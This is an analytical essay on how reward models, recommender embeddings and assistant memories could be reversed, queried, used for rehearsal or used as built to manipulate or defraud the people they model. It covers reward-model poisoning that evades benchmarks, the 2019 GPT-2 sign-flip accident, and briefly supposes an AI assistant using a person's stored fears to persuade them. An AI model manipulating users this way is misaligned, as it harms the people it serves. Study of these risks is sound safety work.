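# Learned preference models and their use against the people they describe

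## What learned preference models record and how they can be turned against people

A preference model is a computer model that uses past data to predict what a person or group will prefer, choose or respond to. Companies use these models to rank posts and products, choose which customers get an offer, and train chatbots to give answers that people rate well. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, hope machines can learn human values in much the same way. But evidence about what people like is also evidence about what they dislike, what frightens them and what makes them give in. How useful this evidence is to someone who means harm depends on what the model stores, which varies a good deal from model to model.

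### What the models contain

A reward model gives a single score to a piece of text, and developers use that score to train other models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) describe the usual training method for reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Crowdworkers follow the developer's guidelines to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, without grading either one. Training then adjusts the reward model until the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones.

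To see what reward models learn, Christian and colleagues had ten openly published ones score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A small model built on Google's Gemma 2 gave "LOVE" about 4.6 and "murderers" −9.5. It gave "blacks" −9.25, nearly as low as "murderers", which the researchers suspect is a side effect of training against harmful answers. If so, the lowest scores reflect both what people abhor and what happened to appear near it in the training data.

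The labels are also unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may pick the longer answer because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. Some of what a reward model records doesn't come from the labellers. Developers build a reward model on top of an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of language model has a lasting effect. With the same developer and the same comparisons, a reward model built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom".

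A user embedding is a list of numbers that represents one person in a recommender system, the software that decides what to show whom. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the classic version, in which each user and each film gets a list of the same length, perhaps 20 to 100 numbers. The system predicts how much a user will like a film by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The paper's example is a viewer called Alice, who leans toward romance and drama. With invented figures, if Alice is (2, 1), *Titanic* is (2, 1) and the horror spoof *Scary Movie* is (−2, −1), her sum is 5 for *Titanic* and −5 for *Scary Movie*. In a real system, the meaning of each position comes from training, and nobody decides in advance that one means romance.

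A low sum such as the −5 mostly means that an item is unlike the things Alice has liked so far, and it shouldn't be read as loathing. Many systems learn from approval alone. *SocRipple* (2025) describes a video recommender whose user embeddings come only from positive signals such as likes. The system recomputes the embeddings daily and uses an index to find similar users. De Pasquale and colleagues note that a missing click may only mean that the system never showed the item.

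An assistant's user model is more intimate. It includes whatever the assistant retains or assembles about one person to guide its later decisions, whether or not anyone can read it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the readable part, using 2,050 stored memories from 80 ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the memories were stored at the user's explicit request. About 52% contained psychological information, mostly wishes and goals but also emotions and beliefs. One published example records a "fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions"; another notes that the user feels lonely at times despite having friends and family. A language model sorted the memories, but it agreed with human annotators on the psychological categories 93% of the time, and most memories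 stayed close to what the user had typed.

OpenAI has since moved from those separate notes toward a background process that works across many conversations and keeps a running summary up to date. The sample trip plan in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the 2026 announcement of the current version, includes a list of things to avoid, and it usefully steers the traveller away from some restaurants because of a dislike of cramped solo seating. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the sources can include files and a connected Gmail account, and warns that the summary users see may omit some of what the system can draw on.

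A user model can also contain information the person never wrote. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates what an assistant has seen from what it has concluded, and gives the example of someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave. The request mentions no job title or diagnosis, but a language model can plausibly infer the person's role, their relationship with their manager and something about their health.

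Another kind of preference model comes from value learning, which infers what humans value from their choices, judgments or behaviour so that an AI system can pursue it. One common method, inverse reinforcement learning, works backwards from behaviour to a goal that would explain it. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) represent a person's values as a set of weights. They simulated a firefighter who put a weight of 0.4 on professional practice and 0.6 on saving lives at all costs, and their algorithm recovered 0.400 and 0.600. But the algorithm had access to the simulated firefighter's complete decision rule, which no real person can provide. They also acknowledge that, in general, many different goals can explain the same behaviour.

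Results from real people are less clear. An earlier paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), used data on 388 Swiss train travellers who had each chosen between two routes nine times. The method sorted them into a group of about 262 who chose by comfort, 88 who chose mainly by travel time and 38 who chose by cost. Separate weights for each group matched roughly 85% of the choices, a modest gain over the 81% matched by a single set of weights for everybody. More relevant here, the groups also differed in trip purpose and household income, although the training had used neither. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but 9% of the whole sample, and household income in the cost group was about 9% below average.

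### A crowd or one person

Most reward models represent the preferences of a group of people. One trained on comparisons from thousands of strangers will give a graphic threat a low score because almost everyone rates such text poorly, but it contains nothing about which particular reader dreads failing at a career change. An assistant's memory can contain that fact, stored under the person's name. Someone who wants to upset or defraud people in bulk can use a model of the population. To find what a particular person fears, they need a model of that person, or at least a way to combine the general model with facts about the target.

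The Swiss groups lie between the two, and developers are filling in the rest of the gap. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) presents reward models that adapt to a single user from a small amount of feedback. It acknowledges that this feedback reflects personal values and habits, and that a model fitted to so little data may learn shortcuts instead of the user's preferences. A badly fitted model is less useful both for helping the user and for working against them, though I would not count on poor fit to protect people for long.

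People disagree about whether to build such models at all. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for building them. It responds to the objection that a detailed profile of someone's psychology is inherently a tool for manipulating them. It replies that fitting everyone to the majority's taste is also manipulation, and that the risks of personalisation are manageable while the harms of refusing it are certain. The first reply seems weak, because a chatbot that ignores my tastes may serve me badly but gives a blackmailer nothing to use. Whether the risks are manageable depends on the safeguards and on who ends up holding the profile.

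### Four hostile uses

*Reversal* puts a minus sign before a preference score, so that the lowest-ranked option becomes the target. The change to the code can be a single character. Training that used to push a chatbot toward the answers people liked now pushes it toward the ones they rejected, though the text it produces depends on the mathematics of the training.

*Questioning* uses the model as a source of information about the person. Someone could infer the person's tastes from a recommender's suggestions. Getting information from an assistant can be simpler. OpenAI tells users that they can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, and presumably the same question works for anyone who picks up the unlocked phone.

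*Practising* means using the model as a stand-in for the person. For example, a fraudster might want a pensioner to transfer money. Trying a thousand messages on the pensioner would fail, because the pensioner would soon call the bank. Trying them on a model takes little effort and alarms nobody, and the fraudster can then send only the message with the best predicted response. How well this works depends on how closely the model's predictions match the person's actual reactions.

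*Use as built* means turning an unmodified model against the people it describes. Many firms run a propensity model, a preference model that predicts how likely a person is to respond to an offer or message. Its arithmetic is the same whether the offer is a loan the customer can repay or one that will ruin them. An engineer who inspected the code would find ordinary marketing software. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that an assistant is no better merely because it "better predicts what a user will accept", and that the mechanism that remembers a preferred tone can also infer emotional dependencies and feed them into hidden engagement targets.

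### What people don't want, what harms them, what they can't resist

These three are easy to confuse, and an attacker who confuses them will fail. For example, a man who bets on football has lost more than he can afford and is trying to stop. His bookmaker texts him a bonus bet, and he takes it.

A model trained on a gambler's clicks might rank bonus offers near the top, so reversing it would never select one. The reversed model would send whatever he is least likely to open, perhaps an advert for knitting patterns, and he would delete it unharmed. But if the model had learned from questions he answered when he was calm, and he had said that bonus offers were the last thing he wanted, the reversed model would select one immediately. Some things would hurt him without appearing at either end of any ranking, such as a quiet increase in his deposit limit, which he neither wants nor fears because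 he doesn't notice it.

The harm in the example happens to real bettors. *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some regular Australian bettors opted out of bookmakers' emails, texts and notifications while others kept receiving them. Over two weeks, the 96 people who opted out placed 23% fewer bets than the 131 who didn't, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms, such as distress about their betting. Earlier interview studies reviewed in the paper found that gamblers describe the offers as appealing when they are betting, and as aggressive and triggering when they are trying to stop.

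I would trust the direction of these results more than their size. Another 151 people were assigned to opt out but never sent the required proof. The analysis excluded them, so those who remained may have been unusually keen to cut down. The outcomes were self-reported and the analysis was exploratory. The experiment tested the messages but did not examine how the bookmakers had chosen who received them.

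Addiction research offers one account of why people keep choosing what they wish to avoid. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) argues that the brain systems behind wanting a reward are separate from those behind enjoying it, and that in vulnerable people repeated drug use increases the wanting while the enjoyment stays flat or declines. In one study it describes, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose or another for salt water. The users insisted that both were worthless and that they were trying each about equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. A preference model trained on the button presses would record a liking for cocaine, while one trained on the users' own reports would record indifference. The theory's application to gambling is less settled than its application to drugs.

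Milder versions are common online. *Recommended Selves* (2026) quotes the philosophers Schuster and Lazar on the person who falls for clickbait but would prefer not to be someone who does. Clicks cannot reveal this preference about one's own preferences, so a system would more or less have to ask. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites work showing that a recommender can exploit the gap between temptation and long-term interest by steering users toward options that engage them but leave them dissatisfied.

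The source of the data therefore largely determines which hostile use is dangerous. A model built from behaviour is dangerous mainly when used as built, because its top-ranked options already include things people can't resist. Reversal is more of a concern for a model built from considered judgments, because its lowest-scoring options are closer to what people actually condemn.

### Who might do it

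The company that holds a preference model can most easily use it against the people it describes, because it has their data, a way to reach them and often a motive. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults built news feeds based on stated values, and their reflections suggested that platforms keep using engagement measures because these suit the platforms' incentives, regardless of what users value.

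An insider who copies the model, or a buyer who acquires it as part of a failed business, may have weight access, meaning they hold the model's internal numbers. They can then modify the model and run it privately as often as they like, which makes reversal and large-scale practice straightforward. An outsider usually has only query access, meaning they can send inputs and see outputs. That is enough for questioning and some practice, but the company can count the queries and cut them off.

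Finally, an AI system acting on its own could use a preference model against someone. An assistant may receive a summary of a person's hopes and worries with each request. If it came to pursue an aim that conflicted with the person's, it could use that summary to persuade them without having to steal anything.

Researchers who work on preference learning raised the concern themselves in 2020. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) examines how to infer what people want while they are still learning. Two buttons, one for an apple and one for a banana, might be wired so badly that the choice of button doesn't affect which fruit comes out. Someone who knows this presses at random, so an observer learns nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again reveals a liking for apples. In simulations,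 such learners sometimes revealed more about their preferences than experts did.

Under the heading "Broader Impact", Giles and Chan then warned that a better model of a person's browsing preferences could make spear phishing, which is fraud by messages tailored to one recipient, more effective. They also observed that a deliberately rude self-driving car is as hard to specify by hand as a courteous one, and that better methods for learning goals from people would make both easier to build. They offered no experiment on either point. Such warnings have since become fairly common in the field. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), for example, trains assistants to adapt to individual users in tasks such as shopping and travel planning, and cautions that others could use the method to drive engagement at the expense of users' long-term interests.

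## What reversing a reward model does, mathematically

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of two responses into the probability that a person will pick one over the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and the sigmoid is the S-shaped function 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points 88% and five points 99.3%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible.

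Because sigmoid(−x) = 1 − sigmoid(x), replacing r with −r gives reply A the probability of being preferred that the original model gave reply B. A model that gave a kind reply an 88% chance of beating a curt one now gives it 12%. The reversed model also fits a dataset with every label swapped exactly as well as the original model fits the true labels. Retraining on swapped labels therefore aims at the same scores as negating r, but takes far more computation.

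A reward model is easy to reverse because of how it is usually built. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) describes how developers take a language model and replace the last layer, which normally picks the next word, with a list of weights that turns the model's internal state into one number. Changing the sign of those weights changes the sign of every score.

Training a reward model on a few swapped labels has a weaker effect than reversing the sign of its scores. Puri and Prakash took an open reward model built on Llama and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial answers, with the harmful answer labelled as the better one. They then tested it on seven other kinds of advice, where the original model had never preferred a harmful answer. It now did so in 86% of pairs after the medical training and 97% after the financial training. The original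 model had scored sound answers about 37 points higher on average, so reversing the sign would have put harmful answers ahead by the same margin. The retrained models put them ahead by only about 3 points. On pairs built from open-ended questions, they still preferred the sound answer most of the time.

The weaker change may be harder to catch than a full reversal. The retrained models lost only about five points on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. A fully reversed model would get most of that test wrong, and anyone who ran the test would notice.

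### What comparisons leave undetermined

The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change the prediction. Labellers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so that number can differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that reward models that differ only in this way predict identical choices.

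For example, suppose one prompt asks for a soup recipe and another comes from someone whose father has just died. A bland recipe might score −3. A cruel reply to the mourner might also score −3, or it might score 97 if all the other replies to the mourner also scored 100 points higher. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well. A low score means an answer is worse than other answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't measure how bad the answer is in absolute terms.

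Developers often fix the constant by convention. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero, because reward models with different constants can't sensibly be combined. This makes the scores more consistent but adds no information about how much the outcomes matter.

In real reward models, the per-prompt constants are less arbitrary than the algebra allows. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) examined six published models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings. On one set of answers, between 34% and 64% of the variation in the models' scores was between prompts, while human ratings of the same answers varied hardly at all between prompts. On another set, where human ratings did differ by prompt, the constants were useful. Subtracting each prompt's typical score before keeping the top 30% of answers made the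 kept answers less helpful for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Someone searching many prompts for the lowest score might therefore learn a little about which situations go worst, though much of the result would be accidental. However, the experiment looked only at high-scoring answers, and low-scoring ones may behave differently.

Labellers could determine the constants by comparing answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical obstacle to this and argues that it can improve the data. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if a model is trained only on comparisons of poems with poems and code with code, its scores give no basis for comparing a poem with code.

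Even within one prompt, a gap in reward measures how consistently people choose, which isn't the same as how much they care. Nearly everyone would choose a dull reply over a spiteful one or a credible threat to their child. If labellers choose the dull reply 99% of the time in both cases, both alternatives score 4.6 points below it. If they choose it over the threat 99.9% of the time, the threat scores 6.9 points below it. The extra 2.3 points come entirely from labellers choosing the threat by mistake less often. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection to the Bradley-Terry formula in general, and adds that real datasets typically contain a single comparison of any two answers, which is far too few to measure a frequency.

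The sizes of the gaps between scores can be measured only because labellers make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons reveal those sizes if the mistakes follow exactly the pattern that the formula assumes. Labellers who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of the scores. An attacker who reads a very low score as a measure of suffering therefore relies on an assumption about how crowdworkers make mistakes.

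We also can't tell from the data whose worst outcome is worse, because adding 50 points to all of Ann's scores and none to Ben's changes neither person's predicted choices. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) explains why pooling single votes from many people can even misidentify which option is better on average. Suppose seven people in ten prefer A by one point, the other three prefer B by five, and a point means the same to everyone. A wins about 51% of the votes, but people would be 0.8 points better off on average with B. Reversing a model trained on those votes would therefore help people on average, because the reversed model would pick B.

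Many comparisons from the same person avoid this problem. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that if the person's choices follow the formula, these comparisons would recover that person's scores up to a constant. This is another reason to worry more about models of individuals than about models of crowds.

The unknown constant has no effect on training a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, but it can matter a great deal for an agent that takes many steps. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) describes a simulated agent with a short route to its goal that does irreversible damage and a longer route that does none. Under the original scores, the safe route earns 1 and the damaging route earns 0. Subtracting a point from every step fits comparisons of equal-length clips just as well, but the safe route then totals −6 and the damaging route −5, so the agent takes the damaging route.

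*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses a point for each step until it reaches its destination. Reversing the sign of the reward gives the agent a point per step instead, so its best plan is never to arrive.

### Training toward the lowest scores

Developers rarely train a chatbot to get the highest score at any cost. They usually maximise the average score minus a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the output probabilities of the reference model, the language model from which training starts:

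average score − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

KL is a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues derive the best possible solution, which earlier researchers had also found:

trained probability = reference probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 100%. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, rewrites the quantity to maximise as a constant minus β times the KL distance between the trained model and the solution above. That distance can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two match.

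*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior over likely text and the score as the evidence. A response that was nearly impossible under the reference model therefore needs very strong evidence to become common.

Reversal changes exp(r/β) to exp(−r/β) and leaves the reference probability unchanged. So if normal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by ten, reversed training divides them by ten. A constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels in both cases.

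Someone tells a chatbot that they have failed a driving test. The reference model is equally likely to give three replies: sympathy with some advice, which scores 2; a curt remark, which scores 0; and an insult, which scores −3. With β = 1, normal training weights the replies by exp(2), exp(0) and exp(−3), or about 7.39, 1 and 0.05. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 1%. Reversed training uses weights of about 0.14, 1 and 20.1, which gives about 1%, 5% and 95%, so the chatbot replies with the insult nearly every time.

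But labellers dislike gibberish too. Suppose a fourth possible reply is a string of random characters that scores −5. If the reference model is as likely to produce it as any of the others, its probability after reversal is about 87%. That falls to about 2% if the reference model gives it a probability of only 0.001 and each of the others 0.333.

| Reply | Score | Normal training | Reversed training | Reversed, gibberish as likely as the rest | Reversed, gibberish rare |
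|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy and advice | 2 | 87.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Curt remark | 0 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| Insult | −3 | 0.6% | 94.6% | 11.8% | 92.7% |
| Random characters | −5 | not available | not available | 87.5% | 2.1% |

Reversing a reward model's score can produce meaningful harm only if something keeps the text close to ordinary language. Otherwise, the lowest-scoring text may be unreadable and therefore harmless. The best-known accidental reversal, at OpenAI in 2019, produced fluent text.

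The tie to the reference model also has to be strong enough. In the example, gibberish scores two points below the insult, so reversed training with β = 1 multiplies its odds relative to the insult by about seven. The reference model had made gibberish 333 times less likely than the insult, so the insult is still about 45 times more likely. With β = 0.25, the same two points multiply the odds of gibberish by nearly 3,000, and it gets about 90% of the probability. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default in their experiments. At that setting the factor would be almost 500 million, although a real training run may stop well short of the mathematical optimum.

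Besides a KL penalty, Rafailov and colleagues tested a method that draws up to 128 answers from an ordinary model and keeps the one with the highest score. Choosing the lowest-scoring answer instead would also keep the output close to ordinary language, because an ordinary model wrote all the candidates. But if one answer in a thousand were gibberish, it would appear in about 12% of batches of 128 and be chosen each time. Larger batches would produce nastier text but also more gibberish.

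Developers sometimes reshape scores before training, often so that training doesn't waste effort on making very good answers marginally better. This offers little protection against reversal. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) flattens scores above a chosen reference answer and leaves them steep below it. In the three-reply example, using the sympathetic reply as the reference lowers the insult's share under reversed training only from 94.6% to 93.5%. A floor under the low scores would affect the range that reversed training favors.

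### The bottom of a recommender's list

Reversing a recommender raises a similar difficulty, though here the useless answers are real products and films. For Alice, the viewer with the numbers (2, 1), *Titanic* scored 5 and a horror spoof scored −5. A reversed recommender would send her whichever item had the lowest score.

Suppose the catalogue also contains a lecture on Portuguese tax law at (−4, −3). Its total is −11, so the reversed system recommends it. Alice might find that strange, but it would hardly hurt her. If she has just lost her husband, a romantic drama about a dying husband could hurt her badly. The drama closely resembles the films she enjoys, so its numbers might be (2, 2). Its total of 6 would put it above *Titanic*, and the reversed system would never choose it.

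Some recommenders have no recorded dislikes to learn from. They learn from pairs with the same sigmoid formula as a reward model, treating any item the user clicked as the winner over an item without a click. Reversing the score is again equivalent to swapping the labels, so the item without a click now counts as the winner, even if the person never saw it. If a service has 10,000 films, has shown Alice 500 and has recorded 50 clicks, then it never showed her 9,500 of the 9,950 films without a click, or about 95%.

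The scores of unseen items depend on how the system is trained. If it learns only from items that people have rated, the score of a film nobody has rated tends to stay near its starting value, often close to zero. If it counts missing clicks as rejections, the bottom of Alice's list fills with things enjoyed by people very unlike her. The lowest score does not identify what she hates in either case.

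A recommender's equivalent of the tie to ordinary language is a record of what the person has seen and turned down. If a service collects one-star ratings and "not interested" clicks, its lowest scores are more informative, but people give such feedback mostly because something bores them. The scores also can't be used to rank victims, because adding a constant to every score on Alice's list leaves its order unchanged, and her −5 may not mean the same as another viewer's.

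### The score inside a trained chatbot

The formula for the trained model also works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r = β × log(trained probability / reference probability) + a constant for the prompt

Rafailov and colleagues call the logarithmic part an implicit reward. In the driving-test example without the gibberish, normal training raised the probability of the sympathetic reply from 33.3% to 87.6%, and the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.97. The same calculation gives −1.03 for the curt remark and −4.03 for the insult. The gaps between successive replies are two and three points, as in the original scores, and adding 1.03 to each value gives back those scores of 2, 0 and −3.

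A company that publishes its chatbot and the model it started from, but keeps the reward model secret, may still have published much of the reward model. Anyone with the weights of both published models can score each possible answer to a prompt by comparing the probabilities the two models give it. These scores rank the answers from most approved to least, without the labellers' comparisons or any further training, and negating them reverses the ranking.

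The disclosure occurs even if no separate reward model is built. Rafailov and colleagues' paper "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" introduced a training method that puts the implicit reward straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the chatbot on the comparisons themselves. The chatbot then serves as both the language model and the reward model.

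In practice, the ratio recovers the developer's reward model exactly only if training reached the optimum. Otherwise it shows how training changed the chatbot, which may differ from what the labellers wanted. The calculation also requires the model that preference training started from. If a developer publishes only an earlier version and the finished chatbot, the ratio mixes the labellers' preferences with everything else the chatbot learned in between. Someone who doesn't know β can still rank the answers, but can't recover the size of the gaps between their rewards.

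A chatbot can also learn a reversed ranking without it showing in what it writes. Puri and Prakash used direct preference optimisation to train ordinary language models on their 1,000 mislabelled pairs. After training, the Llama model assigned the harmful answer a higher probability than the sound one in 67% to 71% of test pairs, up from 25%. But when the trained models answered open-ended questions, an automated judge classed none of the 800 answers as misaligned.

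For most chatbots, the ratio reveals the tastes of many labellers, but the same algebra applies to a chatbot that a company has tuned to one customer's preferences. If the company started from a public model, a thief who copied the tuned version could compute the ratio from the two models and use it to estimate which answers that customer would like least.

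## What reversed and searched preference models have produced

The best-documented reversal of a reward model was an accident. In 2019 OpenAI was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from novels in a cheerful style. A faulty code change reversed the goal, and training ran that way while the researchers slept.

### The 2019 accident at OpenAI

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how the project normally worked. Crowdworkers read a short excerpt from a novel with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. They were told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and not to choose it, even if its attitude was positive. The researchers trained a reward model on about 5,000 of these choices and trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the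 reward model scored highly. In one published example, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, and the trained model has the constable stand up and smile, obviously pleased to see them.

A refactor, meant to tidy the code without changing what it does, flipped the sign of the reward. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers noticed only when training had finished.

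Ziegler and colleagues explain that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, which keeps the text close to ordinary language. This explanation works if "the reward" means the whole quantity that training maximises, which in the paper's formula already includes the penalty. Flipping the reward then reverses the penalty too, and the second flip restores it. If the penalty were flipped only once, training would reward the model for drifting away from ordinary language.

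| What the bug flips | What training then maximises | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | score − β × KL | Cheerful prose |
| The whole reward | −score + β × KL | Gibberish |
| The whole reward, and the penalty inside it | −score − β × KL | Fluent text with very low scores |

In the last row, the penalty has changed sign twice, so it works normally again, while the score has changed sign once. This reading is not stated in the paper, but it fits the paper's explanation and what happened. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, a popular video about the incident, attributes it to a single minus sign. That simplifies the bug, but a single minus sign before the score would have given GPT-2 the same goal.

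Even a working penalty left GPT-2 a lot of freedom. In the normal cheerful-style runs, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL distance at about 10 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. Limiting a model to one kind of text produces a KL distance of ln(1/p) nats, where p is the share of that kind in the reference model's output. At 10 nats, the trained model could therefore write nothing but a kind of text that the reference model writes once in about 22,000 continuations. The reference model had trained on novels and presumably wrote sex scenes more often than that. If the faulty run used the same setting, the penalty would have done little to stop the model from writing only sex scenes.

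Ziegler and colleagues also published results from a related test that had no penalty, in which software trained on product reviews scored the output. The score had its normal sign, so training still rewarded positive text, but the output degenerated into repeated words and phrases such as "Love this ride instantly".

The labelers chose only the best of four continuations and never marked the worst. Two labelers made the same choice just 38% of the time, against 25% for random picking. Yet the model trained on the reversed happiness score converged on sex scenes rather than misery. This is probably because the rule about explicit text was easy to apply, while people can reasonably disagree about which of two sentences is happier. The result revealed a rule that OpenAI had written, but little about what the labelers themselves dreaded.

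The published account is a single paragraph with no sample output or scores, so it is hard to know how extreme the text became. It proposes a safeguard modelled on Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the production line. Any labeler who saw something badly wrong could have halted the training. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that in runs that collected labels during training, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the model generated the sample, so a labeler with a cord might have stopped such a run within the hour. The cord would not stop someone who reversed a model on purpose, because that person would not install one.

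The same bug might have a different result today. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book's course on training with human feedback describes a move from OpenAI's self-adjusting penalty to a small fixed one, or to none at all in many methods for training reasoning models. A fixed penalty does not increase when a model drifts too far. With no penalty, a reversed run is more likely to end in gibberish unless it stops early.

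### What is at the bottom of the ranking

Reversed training steers toward the answers a reward model ranks lowest. Christian and colleagues' 2025 study of ten public reward models shows the lowest-ranked one-word answers. The models' vocabularies held between about 128,000 and 256,000 entries, including pieces of computer code and emoji. The small Gemma-based model that ranked "LOVE" first ranked murder, sexual violence and racial slurs last. A Llama-based model from the same developer ranked mostly broken code lowest. Its last entry was ".assertFalse", a command used in software tests, and words for gay people and for jihadists ranked close to it.

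Christian and colleagues suspect that training against harmful answers shaped the first list and training for helpfulness the second, but they can't confirm it because developers document their training data poorly. Either way, two reward models that do similar work can have very different lowest-scoring answers, so reversing the first might produce hate speech and reversing the second a software test.

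The lowest-scoring answers also change with length. The researchers searched for longer answers that the Gemma-based model would score very low, repeatedly swapping one word or fragment for another without requiring the result to resemble ordinary language. For "What is the best thing ever?" the search ended in strings of meaningless code that scored about −17. The model's lowest-scoring single words, which were violent, had scored about −9.6 on a nearly identical question.

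Christian and colleagues asked "What is the best thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?" and found that the worst answers to the first question were not necessarily good answers to the second. Many entries scored badly on both, including code fragments, which answer neither question. A few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible". When the researchers searched the Gemma-based model for high-scoring short answers to the "worst" question, they found answers built around "regret" and "despair".

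Someone using a reward model to find out what people consider terrible would learn more by asking about terrible things and reading the top of the list than by asking about good things and reading the bottom. This doesn't require negating the scores or changing the model.

The scores are also less precise at the bottom. In all ten models, most entries bunched together at low scores, while a few spread out above them. Christian and colleagues compared the scores with word lists in which experts had rated emotional tone. For the "greatest thing" question, eight of the ten models distinguished more sharply between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. The "worst thing" question reversed this pattern on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. The researchers point out that developers usually ask labelers which answer is better,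 not which is worse, and that this may leave the models less sensitive to differences among bad answers, which reversed training depends on.

Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with people's, using EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things taken from Wikipedia. It had collected 1.8 million choices from about 12,500 users, covering more than 7,000 items. For the 100 items that users ranked highest, the average correlation between the models' order and the users' order was 0.19, or agreement on about 60% of pairs, ignoring ties. For the 100 that users ranked lowest, it was 0.08, or about 54% of pairs. Users put the Holocaust last, and most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

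The website's visitors are volunteers who don't represent the public, and "Which do you rank higher?" is a vague question. Both problems affect the top of the list as well as the bottom, so they don't obviously explain why agreement was worse at the bottom.

Some of the largest gaps between the users' and models' rankings were for groups of people. Users ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models' average rank was about 6,600th. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of minorities appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected answers that reward models learn from, so the models learn to give low scores to the names as well as to the abuse. Reversing such a model would push a chatbot toward mentioning these groups, whether or not the text was hostile to them.

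The models also tended to score common words higher than rare ones, even though how common a word is doesn't affect whether it is a good answer. After the researchers controlled for emotional tone, the effect was clear in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question but in only two for the "best" question.

Real aversion is therefore only one of several reasons for a very low score, and the score alone doesn't show which reason applies. An attacker would have to use their own knowledge of what hurts people to sort the list, and someone with that knowledge needs the list less.

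### Acceptable answers with low scores

Good answers can also score badly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, built a method called REFORM to find them. They trained reward models on two public collections of human comparisons about helpfulness and safety. A language model trained to give acceptable answers then proposed likely next words, and the search picked those the reward model scored lowest. The researchers used Google's Gemini to judge whether the finished answers were still acceptable.

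The search found fluent, acceptable answers that scored below answers people had rejected. Random edits and edits aimed at particular qualities of the text, neither of which used the reward model's scores, largely failed to find such cases. Each reward model has its own errors, and an outsider seems to need the model's scores to find them.

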